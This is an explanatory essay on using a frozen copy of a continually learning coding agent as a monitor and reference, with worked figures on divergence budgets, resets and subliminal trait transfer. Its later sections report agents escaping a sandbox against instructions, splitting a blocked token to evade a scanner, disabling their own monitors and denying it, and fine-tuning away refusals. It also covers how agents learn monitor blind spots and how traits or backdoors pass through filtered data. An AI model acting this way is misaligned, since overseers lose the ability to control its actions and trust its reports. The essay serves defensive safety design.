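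Suppose the copy passed 95% of rollouts in January and the reserve monitor passed 94%, but by June the copy passed 98% and the reserve only 85%. The wider gap suggests that the agent has learned what the copy accepts, and engineers should read the rollouts where the two disagree. The gap could also mean that the reserve is less familiar with the company's new libraries, so planted faults are still necessary. A small gap is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the two monitors may share the same blind spots.

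Every decision based on the reserve monitor makes it slightly less independent. If the company discards a checkpoint because the reserve flagged it, the surviving checkpoints have been selected partly for passing the reserve. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so one verdict a month gives at most six bits in six months, while verdicts on each of 10,000 rollouts a month could give up to 60,000 bits over the same period. The company should therefore consult the reserve rarely and keep its individual verdicts away from the people who design the rewards.

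According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. But if developers respond to a bad result by training until the result improves, the evaluation becomes another training target.

### Improving the judge along with the agent

An alternative to a fixed judge is one that learns about each new exploit. A reader's comment on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that good continual learning could let an agent and its judge develop together, which might get developers out of situations where the agent exploits the judge's biases.

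Gao and colleagues give this view some mathematical support. Suppose a developer divides a training run into k equal stages and trains a new judge on fresh human feedback at each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across stages, the final true reward is β · d · ln k higher than with a single judge. In the earlier example, the true reward at d = 10 would rise from 0.8 with a single judge to 0.8 + 0.4 × 10 × ln 4 = 6.3 with four judges in succession. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, and Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption.

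That gain depends on people outside the system recognising the new exploits and labelling them correctly, which is expensive and becomes harder as the agent's work becomes more specialised. If the judge learns from the agent's outputs without such labels, the two may come to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the work is sound.

Updating the judge also invalidates its audit, which was the reason to trust the frozen copy. Auditors would have to establish again that the judge is safe after each update, and they would have no fixed reference for detecting whether the agent and judge had drifted in the same direction. A company could use an updated judge to supply the reward and keep the frozen copy as the reserve monitor. The copy would still fall behind in skill, but the agent would have had little opportunity to learn the copy's blind spots.

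## When should the frozen copy be replaced?

In the planted-fault example, the company had to retire the January copy as its monitor in March. The easiest replacement is the agent's own March checkpoint, which has learned the internal libraries and can follow the agent's reasoning, but may also have the agent's bad habits.

Suppose the January copy skips the slow security tests on 10% of tickets, the March checkpoint on 50% and the June agent on 90%. For each decision about the tests, this habit adds 1.76 nats to the measured drift if the company compares the June agent with the January copy, but only 0.37 if it compares the agent with the March checkpoint. Replacing the January copy with the March checkpoint would therefore cut the measured drift from this habit by about four-fifths without making the agent any safer.

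Keeping the old copy also causes problems, which differ between the three uses:

| Use | Problem with an old copy | Problem with a new copy |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the agent | The penalty cancels the reward for new skills | The agent can drift just as far again |
| Comparing | Wanted changes bury the unwanted ones | Drift from before the replacement disappears |
| Watching | The monitor flags unfamiliar work and misses real faults | The monitor may share the agent's bad habits |

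The company doesn't have to use the same copy for all three. It could replace the monitor in March and keep comparing the agent with the January copy, since storing another set of weights costs little.

### What a reset does for training

Most of the evidence on replacement comes from RL training. A *reference reset* makes a newer checkpoint of the agent the reference for the divergence penalty. Ackermann and colleagues explain that *ProRL*, a 2025 NVIDIA project on very long training runs, used resets because the penalty eventually outweighed the reward. With a penalty weight β of 0.04, for example, an agent 20 nats from its reference loses 0.8 to the penalty, while a correct answer earns only 1. A reset returns the penalty to zero, so the agent can keep learning.

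In NVIDIA's follow-up, *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They tracked its scores on five benchmarks and usually reset the reference when the scores fell sharply or stopped improving. When they prolonged the first stage of training, the model's score on competitive programming dropped suddenly. After a reset, its scores improved again under the same settings. By the end of training, its average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding.

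These gains can't all be attributed to replacing the frozen copy. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of recent updates, which affects the size and direction of later updates. Between later stages, Liu and colleagues also changed the training data, the reward and the number of attempts per problem.

Ackermann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to compare their summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

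| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On a second task, answering general instructions, resets worked slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models and slightly worse for the other two. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task.

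In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Training to the optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling. After a reset, the next stage starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages the total factor is exp(k · r/β), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/k.

Using the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference and divided β by two in the second stage, by three in the third, and so on. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting the reference. They suggest that a reset holds the model near the good solutions it found in the previous stage, which a weaker pull towards the original doesn't do.

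This equivalence should worry a safety team because, if the rewarded answer is harmful, repeated resets can undo most of the penalty's protection. In the earlier example with two possible answers, training with a penalty of β = 1 raised the rewarded answer's probability only from 1% to 2.7%. If the company resets the reference after each stage, ten stages at β = 1 raise it to 99.6%, the same as a single stage at β = 0.1.

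None of these resets involved a safety audit, and neither did the resets that improved ARMOR's results. Liu and colleagues relied on benchmark scores, and Ackermann and colleagues generally reset the reference every 200 training steps, whatever the model had learned.

### How small steps add up

A company might try to make resets safe by allowing only a tiny divergence before each one. Suppose some measure of the agent's behaviour, such as how risky its edits are, follows a bell curve. For two bell curves of the same width, the KL divergence is half the square of the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. If each of ten new versions moves the centre by 0.2 in the same direction, then

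one step: 0.2² / 2 = 0.02 nats

ten steps: 2² / 2 = 2 nats.

The agent has moved ten times as far as in one step, but its divergence is a hundred times as large. Adding up the ten separate measurements would give 0.2 nats, a tenth of the true figure.

If the ten steps went in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.2 nats. The hundredfold increase occurs when they all go in the same direction, as they might if the same flawed reward drives every update.

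Comparing each version only with the one before it also makes drift look like random variation. With 100 rollouts from each version, the difference between consecutive versions would typically be only 1.4 times its standard error, and engineers would usually ignore it. The difference between the first and final versions would be about 14 times its standard error.

For rare harms, small steps can add up much faster. Suppose the January copy would wipe a customer database once in a billion rollouts, and each new version may diverge from the previous one by at most 0.02 nats per rollout. Applying the exact limit from the earlier section at every step gives the highest possible rates:

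| New versions since January | Highest possible rate of database wipes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 61% |

The tenth version could be 12 nats from the January copy, even though no version moved more than 0.02 nats from the one before. Most of the protection came from how rarely the reference wiped the database. Once the reference does so in 1% of rollouts, a version that does so in 3% is very close to it.

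Keeping the limit tied to January would hold the rate at 0.15% however many versions followed, but 0.02 nats would leave the agent almost no room to learn. The company could instead set a small limit on the divergence from the previous version and a larger one on the divergence from January that triggers an investigation. In the bell-curve example, an alarm set at 0.5 nats from January would go off at the fifth step. The engineers could then decide whether they wanted the change, but only if they had kept the January copy.

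### Refreshing the monitor on the agent's work

The company could also try to update the January copy's knowledge without replacing it. It would fine-tune a duplicate on the agent's transcripts, after removing every rollout that skips the tests or otherwise looks suspicious. The duplicate should then learn the internal libraries from clean examples. However, a model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it.

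Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how the experiments work:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those responses.
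4. They ask the student about animals and see whether it now prefers cats too.

Cloud and colleagues filtered out any response that wasn't in the required number format, and the preference still passed to the student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference also passed through code and written reasoning, which make up much of a coding agent's transcripts.

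*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the teacher and student having started with the same weights. If they did, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. This can happen even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The explanation would apply to a refreshed monitor, because both it and the agent began as the January copy.

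Researchers disagree about whether a shared starting point is essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, but Tang and colleagues found transfer without it, though it was weaker. They tested Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models, and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

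| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Training a monitor from another model family on the agent's work would therefore probably be safer than training a duplicate of the January copy on it, though not completely safe.

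Better filtering may not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones that matched the teacher's numbers only in frequency. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, but in the OLMo models only 5 to 36% did. A filter that checks one transcript at a time can't detect a signal spread across the frequencies of the whole dataset.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers traced most of the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly removed the effect. The company could try ignoring every token on which the agent and the January copy disagree, but those would include the names of the internal libraries, which the monitor was supposed to learn.

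Refreshing the monitor repeatedly doesn't necessarily remove a trait. Vo and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a preference for owls and had it continue number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy produce the next set of sequences, and repeated this for ten generations. Averaged over three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teacher models produced plenty of usable sequences, so these rates may not be typical.

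When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt (its standing instructions), the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its activations still leaned towards owls on every test question. An audit of answers alone could therefore pass a refreshed monitor that had picked up a trait from the agent. Auditors should also compare the monitor's activations with those of the January copy.

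A reference reset could spread traits too. In a second experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text, and training reduced its KL divergence from a frozen teacher at each token. The student came to favour the same animal as the teacher, although the researchers had screened the text for mentions of it. A divergence penalty pulls an agent towards its reference in much the same way. If the company used one agent's March checkpoint as the reference for all its agents, the penalty might pass that agent's habits to the others. The pull would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where the student had no other reward.

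Most of these studies use harmless preferences such as a favourite animal, though *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites evidence that backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) can pass between models in the same way. No one seems to have tested whether a monitor trained on clean transcripts learns to tolerate an agent's misconduct. Until someone does, it is safer to teach the monitor about the libraries from staff-written documentation.

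### Deciding when, and with what

The simplest rule is to replace the copy on a fixed schedule, such as on the first of each month. A schedule makes it harder for staff to put off an inconvenient replacement. But agents don't learn at a steady pace, so the company might discard a copy that still works or keep one that failed weeks ago.

A competence threshold, such as a minimum catch rate for planted faults, shows when the frozen copy is no longer good enough, but not whether its replacement is trustworthy. A company that automatically promoted the latest checkpoint would do so just when the agent had changed substantially since the last version anyone audited.

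The company could therefore put each candidate through the full January audit and compare it with the January copy before promoting it. Of the rules that a company could apply to a large model today, this is the most cautious, but it is expensive, and every new audit is another chance to miss something. Suppose each month's candidate has a 5% chance of a serious new fault, and the audit catches 90% of such faults. The chance of accepting at least one faulty copy is then about 3% over six months and 26% over five years. Replacing the copy only when necessary gives the company fewer chances to miss a fault, but a candidate that has drifted for longer may also be more likely to have one.

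### Certifying a range of updates

If the company could prove in advance that a range of updates was safe, it wouldn't need to audit every new version within that range. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this for small networks in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They give every weight a lower and an upper limit, which define a box of possible settings, and calculate the worst score that any setting in the box could produce on a chosen test.

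For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs, 2 and 1, by two weights and adds the results. It answers correctly if the sum is above 1. If the first weight can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second from −0.6 to −0.4, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, so every setting in the box gives the right answer. If training later tries to raise the first weight to 1.3, the method moves it back to 1.1.

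The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. After each new task, the researchers can certify another box, and later updates must stay inside every box certified so far. Small updates therefore can't add up to a large loss on the certified tests, though the space left for learning may shrink.

The test examples are only a sample, so the proof also needs a safety margin. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To certify 90% accuracy, the worst setting in the box must score at least 93.9% on those examples.

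Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, and on the last layer of a larger image model, ResNet18. In the tests closest to language models, they certified a single layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the outputs of frozen language models. They haven't certified a whole language model. The calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper, so in a large model the method might leave the early layers almost no room to change.

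The method also works much better if developers know what the network will have to learn next. In one test with handwritten digits, a box chosen without that information allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a sample of the second task's data to decide which weights needed room to move, accuracy rose to about 73%.

Even a certificate for a large agent would cover only the chosen test. If the company certified a minimum score on refusing requests for malicious software, the agent could still learn to skip the security tests.

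### Changes planned in advance

Regulators already have rules for products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use machine learning submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will test them, and how it will handle their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

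The EU's AI Act contains a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change doesn't count as one if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

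In January, the company could write a plan of this kind for its frozen copy, allowing a later copy to know the internal libraries and follow the house style, but not to skip security tests more often than the original. A candidate that changed only in the permitted ways would need a shorter audit, and any other change would trigger a full one. The company would still need to compare the candidate with the January copy to see what had changed.

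Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose agent than for a medical device with one job. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) warns that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. For instance, some rules in the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model can gain new ones while people use it.

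Responsibility also becomes less clear. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company that adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The developer is best able to detect the problem, but the insurance agent caused it. Replacing a frozen copy raises the same difficulty. The developer knows how to audit a candidate replacement, but its customer may know better which changes it wanted.

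## How would such a system run in deployment?

No company seems to have described a live agent with a frozen copy running beside it. The sequence below is a design that combines parts researchers have mostly studied separately.

### One ticket from start to finish

In June, the coding agent gets a ticket about a nightly customer data export that keeps failing. The company now has a newer monitor but still measures divergence from the January copy.

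1. The system saves the state of the repository, the agent's weights and its notes. It checks that nobody has altered the frozen copy, and sets the divergence count to zero.
2. The agent reasons about the ticket and writes a command, which doesn't run yet.
3. The copy processes the same text. At each token, the system compares the two models' probabilities and adds the divergence to the count.
4. The monitor reads the command, along with everything the agent has done on the ticket so far, and gives it a suspicion score.
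5. A rule uses the count and the score to choose what happens next.
6. If the command runs, the agent sees the output and writes its next one.

A simple rule might look like this:

| | Monitor sees nothing wrong | Monitor raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence within budget | The agent continues | The command waits for a person |
| Budget used up | The copy finishes the ticket | Work stops, learning pauses, and a person decides whether to roll back |

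A handover to the copy affects only the current ticket. Pausing learning stops all changes to the agent's weights and notes while someone investigates, and it is easy to reverse. The pause has to cover every ticket, because dropping only the flagged rollouts from training would teach the agent to pass the monitor. A rollback, the most drastic response, restores an earlier checkpoint for every ticket and loses whatever the agent has learned since, good and bad.

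The system can count divergence in two ways. It can add up the log ratios for the tokens the agent actually wrote, but some of these are negative, so a run of them lowers the count and allows a larger departure later. Over 5,000 tokens that average 0.001 nats each, chance alone would typically move the total by about 3 nats. The system can instead get a steadier count by calculating the exact KL divergence at each position from both models' probabilities for every possible next token. That figure is never negative, and the models compute those probabilities anyway.

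### A budget of 15 nats

In its series on continual learning, Aether suggests two ways to use a copy of the agent saved just before release. Aether is unsure whether they are the most promising ideas of their kind, and nobody seems to have tested either. In the first, the agent writes until its total divergence from the copy over the rollout passes a threshold, and then the copy writes the rest.

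Suppose the threshold for the export ticket is 15 nats. Each of the agent's ordinary tokens adds 0.001 nats, because the agent has picked up the company's style. Halfway through a 5,000-token rollout, one command adds 12 nats.

| Tokens written | What has happened | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Ordinary work | 2.5 nats |
| Just after 2,500 | The burst of 12 nats | 14.5 nats |
| About 3,000 | 500 more ordinary tokens | 15 nats, and the copy takes over |
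| 5,000 | The copy has written the last 2,000 tokens | 15 nats |

Without the burst, the whole rollout would have cost 5 nats and the agent would have finished it.

If the agent was nearly certain of its command, a score of 12 nats means the copy would have written it about once in 163,000 attempts. The agent may have learned the name of the export server, which the copy could hardly guess, or it may have decided to delete the failed exports so that the error reports stop. The count is 14.5 nats in both cases, so someone or something has to read the command to tell which happened.

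If the command was harmful, the handover also comes too late, because the agent will have deleted the files 500 tokens earlier. A second rule could hold back any single command that scores above, say, 5 nats. It would stop the deletion before it ran, but it would also stop the agent the first time it used the server's name. The rule is therefore best used to choose which commands to review more closely.

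The copy may not be safe either once it takes over. It continues from a transcript that the agent wrote, so it may carry on a pattern that the agent started, like the silence in the teacher experiment of Cohen and colleagues. After an alarm, the company should therefore restore the state it saved in step 1 and have the copy start from there, even though that wastes the first 3,000 tokens.

A KL bound of 15 nats is a weak guarantee. An event that the frozen copy would cause once in a billion rollouts could still happen in about 75% of the agent's rollouts.

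Aether places more hope in what the agent would learn from working under the switch. An agent that loses control whenever it exceeds its divergence budget has a reason to save that budget for the places where its experience matters most. If it dropped the house style and its ordinary tokens diverged by 0.0002 nats each, they would use only 1 of the 15 nats. But the reward determines what matters most. If skipping the security tests earns more reward than knowing the server's name, the agent will learn to save its budget for skipping the tests.

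The budget also runs out sooner as the agent learns. Suppose that by September each ordinary token uses 0.003 nats. The agent then uses 7.5 nats before the burst, and the burst immediately takes it past the limit. At 0.01 nats a token, the agent runs out after 1,500 tokens even without a burst. Unless the company raises the budget or replaces the copy, more and more of the work goes back to the January model, which is the least able to do it.

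### Letting the copy do the work

In Aether's other proposal, the copy handles the ticket, and the agent only writes high-level instructions that go in the copy's prompt. These instructions summarise what the agent has learned in use, under a limit on how far they may diverge from what the copy would have written. They have to be general, so the agent can't use them to steer one particular ticket.

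Advice that the copy would have given anyway uses none of the 15 nats allowed. If the copy would recommend the company's own date library one time in ten, a firm instruction to use it uses 2.3 nats. Adding the name of the export server uses another 12, which leaves 0.7, so the limit allows little more than these two pieces of advice from six months of experience.

A bad instruction may fit within the limit more easily. "The security tests are optional" uses 3 nats if the copy would write it one time in twenty. The limit makes it hard to hide a long message in innocent wording, since 15 nats is about 22 bits, enough to pick out one message from 3.3 million. But most of the protection comes from a person being able to read everything the agent passes on. One page of instructions serves many tickets, so the company can have someone read it carefully. It could also set a much higher limit for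 facts that staff have checked.

The limit has to cover the instructions as a whole, because an agent allowed 15 more nats of revisions every day could pass on 1,500 nats in a hundred days.

This arrangement passes on knowledge much better than skills such as tracing failures through unfamiliar code. A company whose agent has mostly learned local facts would lose little, and the agent would never run a command itself. If the agent has mainly gained skill, the switch preserves more of that gain.

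### What it costs

A separate copy needs as much memory for its weights as the agent does. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so the pair takes up 280 gigabytes. If the agent differs from the copy only by an adapter of 200 million weights, both can share the same base, and the agent adds 0.4 gigabytes. Each model still needs its own working memory for the text it is processing.

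The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a continually learning agent built by researchers at four US universities. MetaClaw trains a LoRA adapter in the cloud when the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting listed on their calendar. Training can pause and resume, so it can use short gaps. A company could use the same gaps to compare each new adapter with the frozen copy before deploying the adapter. MetaClaw also turns failed tasks into written rules and adds them directly to the agent's prompt. Recovering the original agent would therefore require removing these rules as well as detaching the adapter.

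The frozen copy scores everything the agent writes in one pass. It does about as much arithmetic per token as the agent, but it can process a whole command at once, while the agent has to write it token by token. Checking each command before it runs should therefore add little delay. A switch that can take effect in the middle of a command is slower, because the copy has to process each token as the agent writes it.

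Running the monitor also takes computing power. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought.

False alarms may be the biggest drawback, because they use up people's time. Even if a false alarm is unlikely on any single command, the chance of at least one becomes high over a long rollout. The table gives the share of harmless rollouts that would be interrupted at least once, assuming each command has the same, independent chance of a false alarm.

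| Commands in the rollout | 0.1% false alarms per command | 1% false alarms per command |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 33% |
| 400 | 33% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 98% | Almost 100% |

An agent that works for days would need a monitor with far fewer false alarms per command, but a stricter threshold for raising alarms makes the monitor miss more of the commands it should flag.

Handovers also reduce how much the agent learns. The tickets that exhaust the budget are mostly those that need a lot of new knowledge, so the agent could learn the most from them. If 300 of 1,000 tickets end with the copy in control, the company could leave them out of training, but the agent would then never practise finishing its hardest work. If the company includes them, the final reward depends partly on what the copy did. The agent could lose reward after a good start because the copy didn't know the library, or earn reward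 after a bad start because the copy repaired the work.

### An update that users liked

The best-documented rollback of a deployed model is probably that of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

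The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A saved version was useful here, since OpenAI could return within about a day to a model whose behaviour it already knew. But having an old version to compare with didn't prevent the release. OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. Users in the test liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. A frozen copy would have had the same weakness, because comparing the two versions would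 have revealed the fault only if someone had measured sycophancy or taken the testers' unease seriously.

OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update, tested it and released it as a new version, so GPT-4o wasn't learning continually. OpenAI doesn't mention any limit tied to a fixed reference. When it rolled back the update, it restored the previous version, which was itself the product of earlier updates. If an agent changed every few hours, engineers would have many more checkpoints to choose from and be less certain which was the last good one. The agent's notes would also be a problem, because restoring old weights doesn't remove them. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

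### A monitor that reads the whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is more closely related to the monitor. It describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that tests before deployment had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and built on the method. A rollback could not have undone that, which is why the design above checks each command before it runs.

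In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. A monitor that judged each step separately might have approved every step.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. They missed one command that would have killed every process the model had permission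 to kill if it had not timed out.

This is good evidence that a company can run a monitor over long sessions and interrupt them, but weaker evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, though it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A replayed model also doesn't always repeat the same misbehavior. Letting the user dismiss an alarm is convenient, but the user is also waiting for the work, so the company might want somebody else to decide about serious alarms.

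OpenAI's account doesn't mention a frozen copy or suggest that the model was learning from its work, so we can't tell from this case whether a frozen monitor would still be useful after the agent had been learning for months. But the model found ways around fixed controls without further training, and an agent that remembered which attempts had worked would probably get better at it.

### Keeping the copy out of reach

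A reference model is useless as a monitor if the agent can change it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, shows how an agent could do this without intending to escape control. Irregular ran two instances of one open model, both of which loaded their weights from the same checkpoint. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain.

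The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language called kelp and initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent decided that the shared model was at fault, fine-tuned it and replaced it. This changed both the application and every later instance of the agent.

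If that checkpoint had also been the frozen reference, the repair would have overwritten it. The agent and the reference would then have been identical, so the divergence count would have stayed at zero no matter how much the agent had changed.

Along with the repair, the new weights contained some of the training data. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, Irregular had planted six invented values in that data, and the new model could reproduce three of them: a fake access key, an email address and a home address. In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent wrote a program to generate training examples, so it didn't have to ask the model for answers it would refuse to give. Training on these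 examples removed the refusal.

In these controlled experiments, the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the updated model. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had such access, so the obvious precaution is to remove it. They were less likely to propose fine-tuning when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models often proposed it unprompted but were less reliable at completing the whole update.

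The operator should store the frozen copy's weights where the agent has no write permission. The agent's environment should send text to the copy and receive nothing back, since an agent that could see its own scores could search for wording to which the copy assigns high probability.

Signing the weights guards against changes that get past those permissions. After the audit, the safety team computes a short fingerprint of the file, which would differ if even one weight changed. The team signs the fingerprint with a secret key kept on a separate system, and every server checks the signature before loading the copy. A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the team signed, so it may still contain faults that the audit missed. The team should also sign the monitor, the budget and the program that counts divergence, because raising the budget from 15 nats to 1,500 would disable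 the safeguard without changing the copy. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, a vendor's guide, also recommends integrity checks, along with write protection, saved versions and human approval for changes.

The monitor needs to run outside any code that the agent can edit. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October 2026 an agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied doing so. OpenAI had also seen agents start software with monitoring switched off. If every command has to pass through a gateway that waits for the monitor's approval, the agent can't run commands when the monitor is missing.

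An agent that learns by updating its weights can propose new weights without having the power to install them. In the experiment on self-edited weights that The Rio Times covered, the model worked in a closed workspace with no internet access, where it could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, so a check between submission and use would be worthwhile even if nobody suspected the model of bad intentions.

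People can weaken the safeguard too. The team that runs the agent has to deal with every handover and false alarm, so it has a reason to raise the budget or replace the copy with a more lenient checkpoint. A different team should hold the signing key and control the thresholds, and the company could require both teams to approve a change. The second team also needs the authority to pause the agent without the other team's approval, because in the GPT-4o case the people who felt that something was wrong could only advise.
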